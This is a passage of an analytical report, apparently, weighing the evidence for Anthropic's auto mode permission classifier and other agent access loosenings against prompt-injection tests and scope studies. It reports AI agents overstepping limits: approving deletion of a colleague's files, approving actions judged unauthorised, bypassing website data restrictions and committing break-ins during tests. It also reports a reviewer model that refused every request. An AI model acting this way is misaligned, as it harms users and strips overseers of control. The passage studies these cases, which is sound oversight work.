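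If all 720 attempts had been independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are much more alike than runs of ten different scenarios. Counting only the 72 scenarios raises the bound to about 4%, and the right figure lies somewhere between the two. Both bounds apply only to attacks of this kind. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and attacks tuned against the current models might succeed more often.

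The test is also weak evidence for auto mode itself. With every check switched off, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models only 0.09% of the time on average, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of the result and the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. OpenAI's model did worse, but Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection and left out the protections in both companies' browser extensions. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

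Anthropic concluded that auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure it had tested, but gave figures for manual review only in the tester experiment and the comparison of flagged sessions. The results from Apollo and Trajectory Labs show how well auto mode resists attacks, but don't compare it with a human reviewer.

### When nobody has stated the limits

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) found much higher error rates in the models that approve actions in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The agents were given 128 tasks in which they had to cancel jobs, restart services, or clean up branches and stored files. For each task, a reference answer specified what the agent could change, and the researchers counted any other change as out of scope.

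| | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones, so their decisions on these tasks were little better than chance. Codex and Qwen Code blocked permitted actions slightly more often than out-of-scope ones.

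Many of the errors were understandable, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewing model approved. The reference answer allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not mention ownership.

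After the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the share of out-of-scope actions that got through fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and 20–26% for Codex. Permitted actions were also blocked less often, only 2–3% of the time. In some of Codex's remaining errors, its reviewer classified the action as unauthorised but approved it anyway, usually because the damage looked small or reversible.

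The researchers also tried stronger reviewing models, which did not solve the problem. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of the 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. With that model, Claude Code would have been almost useless in practice, because wrongful blocks on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

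It is debatable whether the original 54% counts as a failure of auto mode. The classifier had not been given the rule it was tested on, and the benchmark's requests were deliberately ambiguous. But Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. By that standard, it should have blocked deletions based on vague requests so that the user could decide, but it often allowed them.

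The result for Claude Code is also imprecise. It is based on 24 actions, and when the researchers resubmitted the same 24 under the original requests, the classifier missed 10 in one run and 16 in another. The study also didn't compare the classifier with human reviewers. A developer who reads the prompt might remember whose files those were, which a model cannot look up in the request, but a developer who approves without reading loses that advantage.

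The study's most useful finding for users is that agents mostly stayed in scope when requests were precise. When a request named its target, agents proposed something out of scope for at most 3% of requests. When the request gave only a range of tickets and did not say "my", the figure was 31% for Claude Code and Qwen Code and 75% for Codex. In 384 reruns with the rules stated, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. Making the request more precise therefore helped more than improving the reviewer, and anyone who knows the limits well enough to write them down can do it.

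### Why the results range from 0% to 93%

The tests measured different abilities. A command that erases a disk is dangerous whoever asks for it, so a reviewer can recognise the danger from the text alone. Deleting a branch can be routine or disastrous, so the reviewer also has to know whose branch it is. The table compares the results for Claude Code.

| Test | What the reviewer had to recognise | Share that got through |
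|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions, 72 scenarios run ten times | An attack, which the agent itself usually ignored | 0% |
| Artificial data leaks, 1,000 attempts | Data going to an outsider | 5.7% |
| Apollo's attacks, after the improvements | Attacks hidden in real sessions | 7% |
| Planted dangerous commands, 1,053 cases | Obvious danger | 11% |
| Real overreach, 52 actions | Whether the user had agreed | 17% |
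| Vague requests, 24 actions | Limits that the user usually had not stated | 54% |
| The same 24 actions with the limits stated | Whether the action respected them | 8% |

The classifier did worst when it had to work out what the user had authorised. Both the early analysis by Anthropic, the vendor, and the November study by university researchers point to this weakness. Relying on the classifier by default is therefore better supported for stopping attacks and obvious destruction than for stopping an agent from removing more than it should during a cleanup.

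In a separate test, Yan found that models also struggle to sort tools by what they can do. Yan's prototype let users forbid whole categories of action, such as deleting things. It used Claude Sonnet 5, the same model that reviewed Claude Code's actions in the November study, and failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. Of ten difficult tools that Yan ran repeatedly, five received different action labels from one run to the next.

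### What METR's review adds

These error rates concern files, data and accounts. In its August risk report, Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk that models could cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The rating went from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. Anthropic published its own report on 14 August, the day auto mode became the default for new sessions on most paid plans.

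In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's reasoning (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training that had made the models trustworthy. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

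Why an agent has been safe matters, because limited ability protects only temporarily. An agent that is safe because it always asks before spending money may stay safe as it becomes more capable, but one that is safe because it is too clumsy to do serious harm loses some of that protection with every improvement. In the second case, even a long clean record is weak evidence of how safe the next model will be.

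The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. The review is also little help in judging whether an agent will delete the wrong folder. It is relevant to permissions because even the specialists cannot yet measure this part of the risk well. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring it, and that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safe or only taught them to do well on safety tests.

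### Each loosening and the evidence at the time

The table lists the main steps towards wider access and the evidence publicly available at the time of each. Warnings do not count as evidence of safety because they identify a risk without showing how large it is.

| Date | Loosening | Public evidence at the time | Did evidence come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | Auto-GPT offers continuous mode | Warnings | No |
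| First half of 2025 | Claude Code and Gemini CLI offer ways to skip all prompts | Warnings; no known failure rate | No |
| July 2025 | Comet's agent can open users' email | None; an audit had found ways to steal email, but the details came out later | No |
| October 2025 | Atlas's agent works in logged-in accounts | Warnings without attack success rates | No |
| November–December 2025 | Claude in Chrome opens to all paying users | About 1% of automated attacks succeeded | Yes, but it was too optimistic |
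| March 2026 | Auto mode preview | Error rates, including 17% of real overreach missed | At about the same time |
| July 2026 | Auto mode opens to all Claude Code users | The March figures and an unfavourable outside test | Yes, but it was mixed |
| By August 2026 | OpenAI's cloud browser accepts logins | No attack success rates | No |
| August 2026 | Auto mode becomes the default on most paid plans | Tester experiment, flagged sessions, Apollo and Trajectory Labs | Yes, by one week |
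| 2026, at general release | Auto-approve becomes the default in Claude in Chrome | At most 0.3% of harder attacks succeeded against the newest models | Yes |
| September 2026 | Auto mode becomes the default regardless of plan | The August results | Yes, but nothing new |
| October 2026 | Auto mode announced as the default in most Claude apps | Data for Claude Code only | Not for these apps |

Users who turned off their prompts generally did so before the safety evidence was available. By June 2026, most Claude Code users had skipped the checks or permanently approved a shell command at least once, but Anthropic did not publish the tester experiment until August. The experiment suggests that many of them had lost little protection, but they could not have known that when they changed the setting. The low attack rate with every check off does not justify their decision, because it applies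 to newer models than most of them had been using.

The launches of Comet and Atlas are the clearest cases of agents being given access without public evidence that it was safe. Such evidence was also missing when OpenAI later allowed logins in its cloud browser, though the company may have had unpublished results.

Claude in Chrome has a better record because test results came before both of its steps in the table, although the 1% figure was too optimistic and the evidence for it turned out to be incomplete.

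For auto mode, the order of events is less favourable to Anthropic than the August results alone suggest. In April 2026, Ji and colleagues published a stress test of auto mode. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, most out-of-scope actions were approved, and many actions that changed something never reached the classifier. Some of those would have been file edits inside the project, which Anthropic deliberately leaves unreviewed. But the test came out three months before auto mode opened to everyone and four months before it became the default, so evidence of the weakness that the November study found again was already public.

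The August default still had the strongest support of any step in the table. Anthropic had compared auto mode with what most people were doing, used outside testers and published unfavourable numbers along with the good ones. But outsiders saw the results only a week before the default changed, which is too short to repeat an experiment with 1,000 people. A vendor that chooses both dates can always publish the evidence first, so the order is less informative than whether a bad result would have stopped the change, which only Anthropic knows.

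By the time the default reached every plan in September, there was also new, indirect evidence against it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, attributed the break-ins during its tests partly to a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". Auto mode is supposed to catch agents that go too far to finish a job, but this is the behavior it catches least reliably. Because the tests had run without the safeguards that customers get, the finding was more a reason to repeat the August measurements on newer models than to withdraw the default.

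The October extension is the least well supported of the auto mode decisions, because the published data covered only Claude Code. A coding project usually has version control, and its owner often knows what a shell command does. Someone using another Claude app may have neither advantage, and may want the agent to manage email or calendars, where mistakes are harder to undo.

Two weeks before that announcement, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed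 Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Within the same month, Anthropic tightened access in its own tests because of what it had seen there, but loosened the default for customers of apps for which it had published no comparable results.
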